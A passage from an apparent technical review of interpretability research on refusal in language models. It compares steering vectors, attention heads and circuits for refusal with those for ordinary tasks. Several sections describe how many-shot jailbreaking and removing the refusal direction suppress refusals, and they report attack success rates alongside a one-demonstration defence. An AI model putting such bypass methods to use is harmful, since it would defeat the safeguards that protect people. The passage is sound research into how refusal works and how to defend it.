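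The researchers also added up the causal effects of the 20 strongest heads for each task. The total was high for capital cities, where the function vector worked well, and low for detoxification, where it worked poorly. They suggest that a few heads can carry a precise function but not a broad behavior. They did not test refusal, but if it counts as a broad behavior, their explanation implies that its function vector would be weak, which would fit the modest results of Banerjee and colleagues.

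But the low totals may come partly from the method. Like Todd and colleagues, Brumley and colleagues corrupted each prompt by shuffling its answers. Shuffling the rewrites in a detoxification prompt mismatches them with the sentences, but every rewrite is still polite. The prompt therefore still demonstrates the tone, so restoring the heads that convey it has little effect. Demonstrations of refusal have the same problem.

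Adding the function vector at a later middle layer instead of its usual layer, a third of the way up, improved performance on the two behavioral tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved performance by up to 21%. The researchers had tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but not of the function vectors. Different examples of the same task could also produce in-context vectors with vastly different effects.

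Refusal has features of both groups. It is a change in the manner of a response, but it usually begins with one of a few stock openings, so an experimenter can score it from the first token, as in a task that asks for a country's capital.

Even for a single task, a model doesn't always use the same heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) presented about 50 simple tasks in two ways, with demonstrations and with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so to rank heads they replaced it with an instruction for another task, unrelated real text, or a string of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability. The resulting function vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

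The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. These models have 672 and 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The overlap is therefore far above chance, though most of the heads are different. Vectors built from demonstration activations still worked fairly well when they used the heads chosen for instructions, while the reverse combination usually worked less well. Adding both vectors usually beat adding either alone, but some of that gain may come from the stronger intervention, because adding one vector twice sometimes worked about as well.

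This gives a realistic standard for refusal. If demonstrated refusal and trained refusal shared five of their top 20 heads, they would be about as similar as two ways of asking for a capital city, which are the same task.

Davidson and colleagues also found a possible reason why trained behavior might use other heads. In the OLMo 2 models, function vectors from demonstrations already worked in the base model, while those from instructions improved after training on example replies and again after training on preferences between replies. The number of shared heads was the same in the base and chat versions of each Llama model. Further training therefore seems to add a second way of identifying a task while leaving the first mostly unchanged. Refusal also comes mainly from training after the base stage, so it may have more in common with following instructions than with learning from demonstrations.

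### The heads that write refusal

*Refusal mechanisms*, a forum post about Llama 2 7B Chat, describes a search similar to the one for function vectors, in which researchers copied activations between runs to see which ones restored refusal. At the token they studied, most of the effect came from heads in layers 5 to 10, and a small set of heads contributed most. Those heads seem to be enough to cause refusal, but the model doesn't need them. It still refused a harmful prompt when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, so it must have other ways to produce refusal. Function-vector scores have a similar limit, because they measure whether a head can restore a task and not whether the model depends on that head.

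Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads of the same model by how much each one writes along the refusal direction r:

score = |head's output · r| / |r|

A few heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful requests tested. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle to upper layers, above most of those in the forum post. The two lists may capture different stages, with early heads starting the signal and later ones copying or strengthening it. The score also ignores sign, so a head that writes against refusal can rank high. A head above the layer where r comes from can't have helped produce r.

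Different ranking methods can select different heads even for the same concepts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by causal effect, as is done for function vectors, and separately by how consistently they represent a concept across formats. The top 20 heads on the two lists had almost none in common. No published study appears to have compared the heads of Huang and colleagues with function-vector heads, and if the two sets barely overlapped, the ranking methods could be the reason.

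Refusal seems to involve more of the model than an ordinary task. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that, in four models, reproducing 88 to 101% of a refusal vector's effect took 28 to 48% of the components before the injection point. Todd and colleagues used only about 2% of the heads for ordinary tasks. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes the small networks as well as the heads, and reproducing nearly all of an effect takes more components than reproducing most of it.

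A newer method could produce comparable lists of components, such as attention heads, for refusal and ordinary tasks. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) selects components by their causal effect on the contrast between whole replies, so the method doesn't need a single correct next word. The paper applies it to refusal, flattery of the user and writing style in three models.

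Other head-level studies support a division between judging and declining. *ConsisGuard* (2026) applies the function-vector formula to guard models, which judge whether content is safe. It makes one vector from the heads behind the model's reasoning about safety and another from the heads behind its verdict. The two sets of heads are partly different. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the late signal specific to missing knowledge, which weakened the signal much more than switching off random heads did. However, those ten heads help specify the reason for a refusal and may have little to do with the decision to refuse.

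### The components that respond to a refusal vector

Two vectors from different heads could still act through the same later components. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* with refusal vectors made in three ways. The first was the usual difference in means. They trained the second to make refusals more likely, word by word, and the third to favor one kind of reply over its opposite. None of the three came from demonstrations in the prompt.

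For each vector, they looked for a circuit, meaning a set of connections between components that passes on the vector's effect. They estimated how much each connection contributed, built a circuit from those that contributed most, and held the rest at their values from a run without the vector. In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 connections recovered 85% of the effect of the difference-in-means vector. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B also needed roughly a tenth of their connections.

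In Gemma and Llama, where they compared all three vectors, the cosine similarities between vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Their circuits nevertheless overlapped by about 90%, on this measure:

overlap = number of shared connections / number of connections in the smaller circuit

Two random circuits, each with a tenth of the connections, would overlap by about 10%. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10%. As in the toy example, these vectors from a real model point in quite different directions but have the same effect through the same later components.

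The vectors may share a small useful part. Cheng and colleagues could set about 85 to 96% of the numbers in a vector to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. The remaining numbers were in the same positions across the three vectors more often than expected by chance.

They also examined how attention heads pass the vector on. A head determines where to look and what to copy from there, and the researchers held each of these at its value from a run without the vector. They separately removed the vector's direct effect on the small networks. The table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that each model still answered when the difference-in-means vector was pushing it to refuse:

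| Change during injection | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Hold fixed where heads look | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Hold fixed what heads copy | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Remove direct effect on small networks | 29% | 53% | 62% |

The refusal vector works almost as well without changing which words the attention heads attend to. If it worked by making the model check the request for signs of harm, we would expect the heads to attend to different words, and holding their attention fixed should have weakened the effect more. The result fits a vector that encodes a decision to refuse better than one that encodes a rule for when to refuse, but it isn't conclusive, because earlier layers may already have gathered all the information such a rule would need. Running the same test on an antonym vector would show whether ordinary tasks differ.

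An ordinary task would also have been a useful control for the overlap. Some connections may matter for almost any vector that changes a model's replies, and these could account for part of the 90%. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so they can't distinguish a circuit for refusing from a circuit for steering in general. They also injected all three vectors at the same layer and traced only the connections from there onward. The experiment therefore shows how a model responds to a refusal vector, but not which heads produce one when a harmful request comes in.

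### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a refusal vector from demonstrations with the refusal direction in the same model. Wang and colleagues come closest, but their prompts contain an instruction to refuse instead of demonstrations. They found that a single direction was enough to control refusal that comes from safety training, but even five directions could not reliably control refusal that comes from an instruction. Instructions and demonstrations use partly different attention heads, so refusal learned from demonstrations could behave differently from both.

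Llama 2 7B Chat would be a convenient model for the missing experiment, because researchers have already made ordinary function vectors, a refusal direction and lists of refusal heads for it. A second model with weaker safeguards would leave more room for a vector to have an effect. The prompts should demonstrate both halves of the rule, with declined harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and should end in a new request of either kind. The experimenter would then take two averages over the chosen heads:

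f₁ = mean output when the new request is harmful

f₂ = mean output when the new request is harmless

Keeping them apart matters. Averaging over all the prompts together would cancel much of the decision, because the model is about to decline in half of them and about to answer in the other half. Separate averages allow two different vectors:

decision vector = f₁ − f₂

rule vector = ½(f₁ + f₂) − c

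Like the refusal direction, the decision vector is a difference in means, but it is computed from prompts with demonstrations and uses only selected heads. The rule vector keeps what the two averages share, including the prompt format. To control for the format, c is computed from the same prompts with each demonstrated answer replaced by an irrelevant sentence of similar length. These altered prompts can also replace the shuffled ones when ranking heads, where the correct opening depends on the new request.

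The comparison would need several controls:

1. A version of the refusal direction with harm canceled, as in *ALTSTEER*, to see whether a low cosine comes from harm.
2. A function vector for antonyms, to show how much similarity and circuit overlap an unrelated task produces.
3. A function vector from an instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, to show how much two ways of prompting the same rule differ.
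4. A vector from declined harmful requests alone, to show what the answered harmless ones add.
5. A random vector of the same length.

The experimenter should inject all the vectors at the same layer and tokens, over a range of strengths, and record the log odds of refusal separately for harmful and harmless requests. They would still need to check full replies, because a reply whose first word has changed can still continue as an ordinary answer.

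If the decision vector raised b and acted through the same circuit as the refusal direction, while the antonym vector used a different one, refusal learned from demonstrations and refusal learned in training would share at least their last step. If the rule vector raised w, the demonstrations would have produced something that the refusal direction lacks, and refusal would look much more like an ordinary task. If the rule vector did nothing, the model might still be learning the rule from the demonstrations, but in a form that one average over a few heads can't capture. Running the same prompts with the demonstrations left in place would show whether the model had learned the rule.

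## Refusal set by the prompt and refusal set by training

A prompt can order a chat model to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether this kind of refusal depends on the same directions as the refusal produced by safety training. If it does, the two kinds of refusal share at least part of their representation.

### Refusing on orders

The researchers used two chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and built two sets of vectors in each. Each set came from 200 pairs of texts. For each pair, they subtracted one last-token activation from the other:

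safety difference = h(harmful request) − h(harmless request)

general difference = h(harmless question and a refusal) − h(same question and a helpful answer)

From each set they extracted one, two, three or five main directions. They defined the "steering dimensionality" of a behavior as the smallest number of directions that controls it reliably. Directions control a behavior if they pass the two tests that Arditi and colleagues used, adding the directions and removing them, while the text stays coherent.

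For refusal that comes from safety training, directions beyond the first added little in either model. For refusal in general, removing even five directions was not enough. Llama still refused, while in Qwen the removal affected refusals but also made the text incoherent.

The two sets of vectors come from different contrasts, which makes the apparently sharp difference between the two kinds of refusal hard to interpret. The safety activations were taken just before a reply, and the general ones at the end of a finished reply, as in Hazra and colleagues' safety vector. In Llama, the general directions also failed to suppress refusals of plain harmful requests, which a single safety direction can suppress. The failure of the five general directions is therefore at least partly due to how the vectors were made, and is weak evidence that refusal set by the prompt is complicated.

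A second result avoids this problem because it uses one set of vectors throughout. Removing the safety directions had little effect when the prompt ordered the model to refuse every request. But when the prompt told the model to decline harmful requests, removing one safety direction suppressed the refusals. The difference in this experiment is therefore between conditional and unconditional orders, rather than between prompts and training.

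One explanation is that the safety direction partly represents harm. If a model no longer represents a request as harmful, an instruction to decline harmful requests doesn't cover that request, but an instruction to decline everything still does. Refusal set by the prompt and refusal set by training could then have different triggers but share the final step of declining. Joad and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since many refusals on other grounds remained after the safety direction was removed.

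A fairer comparison would take both sets of activations from the end of the prompt. For ordered refusal, it would compare the same harmless question with and without the order, much as Dherin and colleagues did with a safety instruction. Neither prompt would contain anything harmful, and the model would be about to respond in both cases. The order's wording would still affect the difference in activations, so the experiment would also need a control order unrelated to refusal, such as an order to answer in French.

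### Demonstrations of compliance

Chat models already refuse most harmful requests, so demonstrations of refusal can't change their behavior much. But a long prompt full of examples in which an assistant helps with harmful requests makes many models more likely to help with the next one. This attack is called many-shot jailbreaking. Dai and Patel (2026) used such prompts in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* to find out what rule a model learns from the examples.

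They mixed two kinds of demonstration. In a benign one, the assistant helps with a harmless request. In a harmful one, it helps with a harmful request. If N(b) and N(h) are the numbers of each, three hypotheses predict how often the model will comply with a new harmful request:

- Total count: compliance depends only on N(b) + N(h), because every example teaches "the assistant complies".
- Harmful count: compliance depends only on N(h), because the model helps with harmless requests anyway and learns nothing from seeing it done.
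- Joint count: both numbers matter separately, and benign examples may either raise or lower compliance.

The total-count hypothesis is the mirror image of blanket refusal, since it describes a rule that ignores what the request is about.

Dai and Patel tested four chat models on 1,404 harmful requests. They first kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the harmful share. Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance should have stayed flat, but it generally rose with the harmful share in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The pattern held when the benign requests only sounded harmful, and when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests with the same sentence structure. These three models evidently respond to the harmfulness of the demonstrated requests and not just to their topic or style.

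The researchers also reject the total-count hypothesis for the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, but their evidence is weak. Demonstrations of either kind barely affected this model, and with the harmless rewrites, the harmful share made no significant difference.

To separate the other two hypotheses, they kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted this equation:

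log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N(h) + 1) + β₂ log(N(b) + 1)

The sign of β₂ shows what benign demonstrations do:

| Model | β₂ | Effect of benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | Less compliance with harmful requests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | Less compliance with harmful requests |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly more compliance |

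With natural logarithms, increasing the number of benign demonstrations from 0 to 31 changes the log odds by 3.47 × β₂. In Gemma the change is −0.70, which would lower a 50% compliance rate to 33%. In GPT-OSS it is +0.11, which would raise a 10% rate to about 11%. The effect in GPT-OSS is statistically significant but too small to matter much.

Dai and Patel suggest that in Gemma and Llama, benign examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. When a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. Attention weights sum to 1, so benign examples might draw attention away from the harmful ones, but that alone could at best return a model to its compliance rate without demonstrations. Benign examples must therefore strengthen refusal, unless any long and mostly ordinary conversation has the same effect.

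The effect of benign examples also depends on training. OLMo's developers release intermediate versions of their models, so Dai and Patel could repeat the test at three stages. After training on example replies, β₂ was +0.092, so benign examples in the prompt made the model more likely to help with harmful requests. After preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two replies, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer distinguishable from zero, and this remained true in the final version.

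Preference optimization therefore seems to separate general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests. The evidence comes from one family of models. The training data also changed between stages along with the method, so the method may not be responsible for this separation. Dai and Patel measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether the model's internal representations changed too.

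### Refusing in the demonstrated format

Dai and Patel also checked whether a model that refuses still follows the demonstrations in other ways. They began every demonstrated reply with a fixed phrase and counted how often the model copied it. When the phrase was the neutral "Answer:", Llama used it in 86.9% of its refusals. It had learned this format from the prompt and used it while refusing, so trained refusal doesn't switch off in-context learning in this model.

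When the opening phrase promised help, Gemma copied it in 52.1% of the replies that complied and 0.1% of the refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides whatever the model has learned from the prompt. A promise of help contradicts a refusal, but that alone doesn't prevent copying, since Llama put the same promise in front of about half of its refusals. The two models do seem to differ, though it is less clear that Gemma's refusals block everything in the prompt. The neutral phrase would be a cleaner test because it doesn't contradict a refusal, but Gemma seldom copied it in any reply.

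### What happens to the activations

We can't tell from a model's behavior whether harmful demonstrations act on its trained refusal mechanism or work around it. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted two axes to the last-token activations of separate harmful and harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then tracked the activation of one harmful request as they put more harmful demonstrations before it. With one demonstration, the request's activation lay among those of harmful prompts. As they added more, it moved progressively toward those of harmless prompts, and with 16 it lay among them.

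So the demonstrations do move the activation along the contrast that researchers use to compute the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at a prompt's last token cluster mostly by the response that follows. This shift may therefore only reflect that the model is about to comply, and it doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the request as harmful.

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of training. In their account, each demonstration shifts the activation roughly as one training step on the same example would:

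shift from N demonstrations ≈ shift from one small training step on those N examples

If this is right, refusal set by the prompt and refusal set by training differ mainly in how long they last. However, the derivation assumes small steps and keeps only first-order terms, so it makes the comparison plausible but does not show that a real model behaves this way. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and compare the two shifts.

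To defend against the attack, they added one fixed example of a declined harmful request near the end of the prompt. On one set of harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate in Llama from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same example at the start of the prompt only cut it to 58%.

That single example is consistent with "refuse everything", yet Llama's refusal rate on the harmless prompts of XSTest hardly changed, from 9.0% to 9.2%. The example doesn't show a harmless request being answered, so the model must have learned to refuse only harmful requests in its earlier training. This is the clearest case so far of a refusal demonstration triggering a rule already in the weights.

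### Do demonstrations and vectors change the same belief?

Bigelow and colleagues treat demonstrations as evidence for a concept and steering as a change to its prior odds. Their full equation puts both into one sum:

log odds of the behavior = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, m is the strength of the steering vector and N is the number of demonstrations. The other numbers are fitted to the model's behavior, and α makes each further demonstration count for less. Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, it takes 16 demonstrations to reach even odds, because √16 = 4. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log odds reduces that to 4, because √4 = 2.

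They tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no answers in character, and they added a difference-in-means vector for the persona at various strengths. At strengths not used to fit the equation, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior. Results were similar for two other small models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and a task without a persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

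The equation holds only within limits. Very strong steering pushed the answers toward chance, and steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini. The researchers also did not test refusal.

The good fit also doesn't show that demonstrations and vectors act on the same quantity inside the model, since two unrelated mechanisms that each add to the score for "Yes" would produce the same sum. An exploratory test by Bigelow and colleagues suggests some difference between them. When they computed the steering vector from prompts that already contained demonstrations, its similarity to the original vector dropped suddenly after the first example. The new vector also steered the model more weakly than the original vector of the same length. They have no explanation for this.

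If the two competing concepts in the single-belief account are "this assistant answers anything" and "this assistant declines harmful requests", both predict a helpful answer to a harmless request. A benign demonstration is therefore not evidence for either, and β₂ should be zero. Dai and Patel's results match this prediction for OLMo but not for Gemma or Llama.

The account can still hold if the requests count as evidence as well as the answers. Suppose 90% of requests are harmless in conversations with an ordinary assistant, but only 50% are in conversations with an assistant that answers anything. Each harmless request then adds log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, to the log odds that the assistant is the second kind. A model that had learned something like this would become more careful after benign demonstrations, without a second mechanism. The numbers are invented, and Bigelow and colleagues'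 equation scores only the answers, so this is a possible extension of their theory, not a result.

### A contrast that could isolate the rule

The persona experiments also suggest a way to build a better refusal vector. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A vector that merely favored "Yes" would have raised the share of in-character answers on one half and lowered it on the other. The vectors raised the overall share, so their effect must have depended on the statement.

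This worked because the contrast was balanced. Bigelow and colleagues compared answers in character with answers out of character, and each group contained both words. The same design for refusal would look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Example | Harmful request | Declines | Response fits the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted: harmful, declined | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanted: harmless, answered | 0 | 0 | 1 |
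| Unwanted: harmful, answered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unwanted: harmless, declined | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average wanted minus average unwanted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Harm and declining both cancel out, leaving anything the model represents about whether a response suits the request. If adding this vector made a model refuse more harmful requests and no more harmless ones, the vector would carry or trigger the rule, which the usual refusal direction doesn't seem to do. If models don't represent whether a response suits the request, the vector would have no useful effect.

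### Refusal in models without safety training

Base models offer a cleaner test of what a prompt can do, because they have had little or no training in refusal. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to turn base models into assistants by prompting alone. Their prompt combined general instructions, which covered harmlessness and the option to decline, with a few carefully styled examples. ChatGPT then scored the safety of the replies to 200 malicious requests on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B:

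| Model and prompt | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Base model, request only | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain examples | 1.97 |
| Base model, instructions and three styled examples | 4.29 |
| Base model, instructions and eight styled examples | 4.97 |
| Chat model | 5.00 |

A prompt can thus bring a base model close to its safety-trained version on this measure. It's harder to tell which part of the prompt is responsible, though the instructions probably account for most of the effect. Plain examples made little difference. In the much larger Llama 2 70B, the instructions and a single example about renewable energy raised the score from 1.50 to 4.88, so at least one base model became much safer without seeing a demonstration of refusal.

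These scores also measure safety rather than refusal. In one of the prompt's examples, a user who feels wronged asks a morally troubling question, and the reply comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and offers better suggestions. A base model that imitated this style would score well but seldom refuse outright.

Lin and colleagues also took chat models' replies and checked how each token ranked in the base model's predictions at the same point. For Llama 2 7B, the chat model's token was the base model's top prediction 77.7% of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic and included "sorry", "cannot" and the beginning of "apologize". The differences were largest early in the reply. By this measure, safety training mainly makes certain openings more likely, and the base model can already continue from them.

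Some base models refuse without any such prompt. In a test with 100 harmful requests, three base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. One possible reason is that their training data contained replies from ChatGPT or similar assistants. That can't explain the refusals of LLaMA 1 7B, which refused about half of the requests even though its training data predates ChatGPT. But its refusals were often short and blunt, and many claimed a lack of understanding or ability. Sentences such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common on the internet for reasons unrelated to safety.

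Pythia 12B, another base model trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them after an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant, though many replies again said the assistant lacked the ability to help. Refusal in a base model therefore depends on both training and the prompt, because the model learns from its training text to write a character who declines requests, and the prompt determines whether it writes as that character.

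### Moving the direction between base and chat models

If safety training only strengthens a mechanism that base models already have, a refusal direction from one version should work in the other. The chat model's direction does work in the base model. Adding it made the three base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and they also refused harmless ones. Removing the direction suppressed the base model's own refusals in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but it did not prevent refusals in LLaMA 1, so that base model must have some other way to refuse.

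The reverse transfer is weaker. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, worked with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version that other developers had trained on example replies, and Meta's own chat model. They computed a refusal direction in each and added it to that model or to a later one. The table shows how often each model then refused 100 harmless requests:

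| Direction added | Base model | Trained on example replies | Meta's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the model trained on example replies | not tested | 100% | 98% |
| From Meta's chat model | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The base model's direction also differed greatly from the other two, and removing it from the chat model hardly affected refusals. Du and colleagues conclude that further training changes the refusal direction.

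A comparison with the direction that separates true statements from false ones makes this more convincing. This direction, computed with the same method, was nearly the same in all three versions. The base model's vector could flip the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as the chat model's own vector. So further training changes the directions for some behaviors, including refusal, but not for all. Four demonstrations in the prompt set up the true-or-false task in these tests, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between refusal and a behavior set up in context.

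Still, the 8% may exaggerate the difference. In the base model, the vector raised the refusal rate from 1% to 59%, an increase of about 5 in the log odds. Without the vector, Meta's chat model refused none of the 100 harmless requests, so its true rate is unknown. If that rate was 0.06%, the same increase in log odds would bring it to 8%. The vector might therefore shift the log odds equally in both models, with the chat model starting from a much lower refusal rate. The 85% in the third model is also substantial transfer, so it's odd to group it with the 8% as a failure.

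The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction mostly reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests that it answered. That direction should represent harmfulness much more than refusal. Perhaps the base model can refuse but seldom does so in response to harm, and training connects the two. This would explain why the chat model's direction works in base models, since they would already respond to a refusal signal when an experimenter supplies it.

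Different developers separately trained Meta's chat model and the version trained on example replies from the same base model, yet the direction from one caused 98% refusals in the other, as the table shows. The two rounds of training apparently produced compatible ways to refuse. Either the base model contains a natural place for refusal that its own difference in means doesn't pick out, or the two sets of training data had something important in common.

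### What repeated openings do to the direction

One thing that sets of refusals have in common is how they begin. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" help explain why a single direction controls refusal. The argument starts with what happens when a model trains on the first token of a refusal. In the last layer, the training signal calls for this change to the activation:

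change ∝ w(r) − [p(1)w(1) + p(2)w(2) + …]

Here r is the first token of the refusal, w(k) is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p(k) is the probability it currently gives that token. The change moves the activation toward the refusal's first token and away from what the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", every example contributes the same w("I"), whatever the harmful request was about, so the changes point largely the same way.

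Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of a set of vectors. For the first tokens of the refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank of the openings = 1 / share of the most common opening

The result is 1 if all refusals open with the same token, 2 if half of them do, and 8 if there are eight equally common openings.

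The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public versions from each training stage. The base version barely refused and had no working refusal direction. After training on example replies, the model had one, and it was closely aligned with the refusal directions of all later versions. In the finished chat model, Labunets computed how training on refusals would change the activations for harmful prompts. On average, the changes pointed along the refusal direction, while training on other kinds of reply would have moved the activations the opposite way. The stable rank of both the changes and the refusal activations was about 1 to 3, although each set covered 60 prompts.

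The main axis of the changes only partly matches the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.56 in the middle layer that Labunets used to find that direction. This is far above chance in a space of 2,048 dimensions, but other influences, such as the harmfulness of the requests, could also affect the axis.

A controlled experiment by Labunets gives stronger evidence. Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different refusal openings from 1 to 16, and compared the versions once each refused about 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then suppressed fewer of the refusals. The variety of openings can therefore affect the geometry of refusal even when the questions are harmless. But the experiment used one small model and a small set of questions, and the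 versions needed different amounts of training to reach the same refusal rate.

If the result holds more widely, the refusal direction is partly a product of how developers word their training data. The result would also weaken one apparent similarity between refusal and in-context tasks, that a single vector can produce either. One vector may be enough for refusal because so many refusals start with the same few words. That can't explain the capital-city task, where answers such as "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima" start with different tokens. One vector may be enough there because the model has compressed a rule.

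## Stability across prompts, formats and languages

If stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" help explain the refusal direction, it might fail where those phrases change, for instance in Thai. A vector for antonyms might also fail when the answer has to be a letter such as "(b)" instead of a word. Whether a vector counts as stable depends on which of three things a researcher measures:

- Angle: vectors made from two kinds of prompt point the same way.
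- Transfer: a vector made from one kind of prompt works on another kind.
- Sampling noise: repeating the extraction with new prompts of the same kind gives nearly the same vector.

Sampling noise limits how similar two vectors can be. If vectors from small samples each have a cosine of c with the vector that unlimited prompts would give, and their errors are unrelated, they look like (c, √(1−c²), 0) and (c, 0, √(1−c²)), so their cosine with each other is c². When c is 0.9, two samples of the same kind of prompt have a cosine of only 0.81. A cosine of 0.8 between two kinds of prompt would then not be evidence that the kind of prompt affects the vector.

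### Function vectors in other formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka and colleagues tested whether a task has one function vector or a different one for each way of presenting it. They used seven concepts, including cause and effect, antonyms and plurals, each in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs involving French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They wrote 50 prompts for each concept in each format and ran them on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

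Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept produced nearly perpendicular vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group when the model had to answer with the word itself, so the answer letters don't explain the grouping.

This could happen even if the vectors share an antonym component. Let four invented numbers stand for "antonym", "synonym", "open-ended" and "multiple choice":

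antonym, open-ended = (1, 0, 3, 0)

antonym, multiple choice = (1, 0, 0, 3)

synonym, open-ended = (0, 1, 3, 0)

The two antonym vectors have a cosine of 0.1, while the antonym and synonym vectors in the same format have a cosine of 0.9. Format affects the cosine more than concept does because the format component is larger and computing a function vector involves no subtraction. A small shared concept component would barely raise the cosine, although Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared component should show up there.

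Transfer is a better test of whether the vectors share anything useful. The researchers took the average output of one attention head on intact prompts in one format and put it into a run on a damaged prompt in another. The table shows how much the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer in Llama 3.1 70B:

| Output taken from | Put into | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 |
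| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 |
| English | French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

So an output from multiple-choice prompts can raise the right answer's probability by 23 percentage points in an open-ended prompt, even though the function vectors for the two formats are nearly perpendicular. In the invented example, this would happen if the later layers responded to the first number and only a little to the format. Transfer in the other direction almost entirely fails, possibly because a multiple-choice question also requires comparing the options and finding the matching letter, which open-ended prompts never demonstrate.

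### Heads that represent a concept and heads that act on it

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that track the concept whatever the format. They compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and gave the head a high score if the outputs were similar when the prompts shared a concept and different when they didn't. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but even the top 100 of each kind in Llama 3.1 70B had only six in common.

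To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations, so that either task was a sensible continuation. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B leaned toward French. They then added an antonym vector at the last token and recorded which tokens gained the most probability:

| Format the vector came from | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
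|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 points |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector therefore carries the language or the bracket as well as the task. Part of what it carries is quite general, since function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models toward French answers almost as strongly as those from French prompts did.

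Concept vectors are more stable, but they have almost no effect on a query with no examples, so they can strengthen a task already in the prompt but can't introduce one. The heads that represent a concept most consistently are not the ones that make the model act on it. Zhao and colleagues found something similar for refusal, where a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

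### Function vectors in other wordings

Changing a prompt's wording harms vector transfer much less than changing its format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The capital of {X} is", "capital({X}) =" and "Which city is the capital of {X}?". Nadaf then tested each template's vector on the other seven, giving 56 transfers per task. Across the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, this makes 4,032 transfers.

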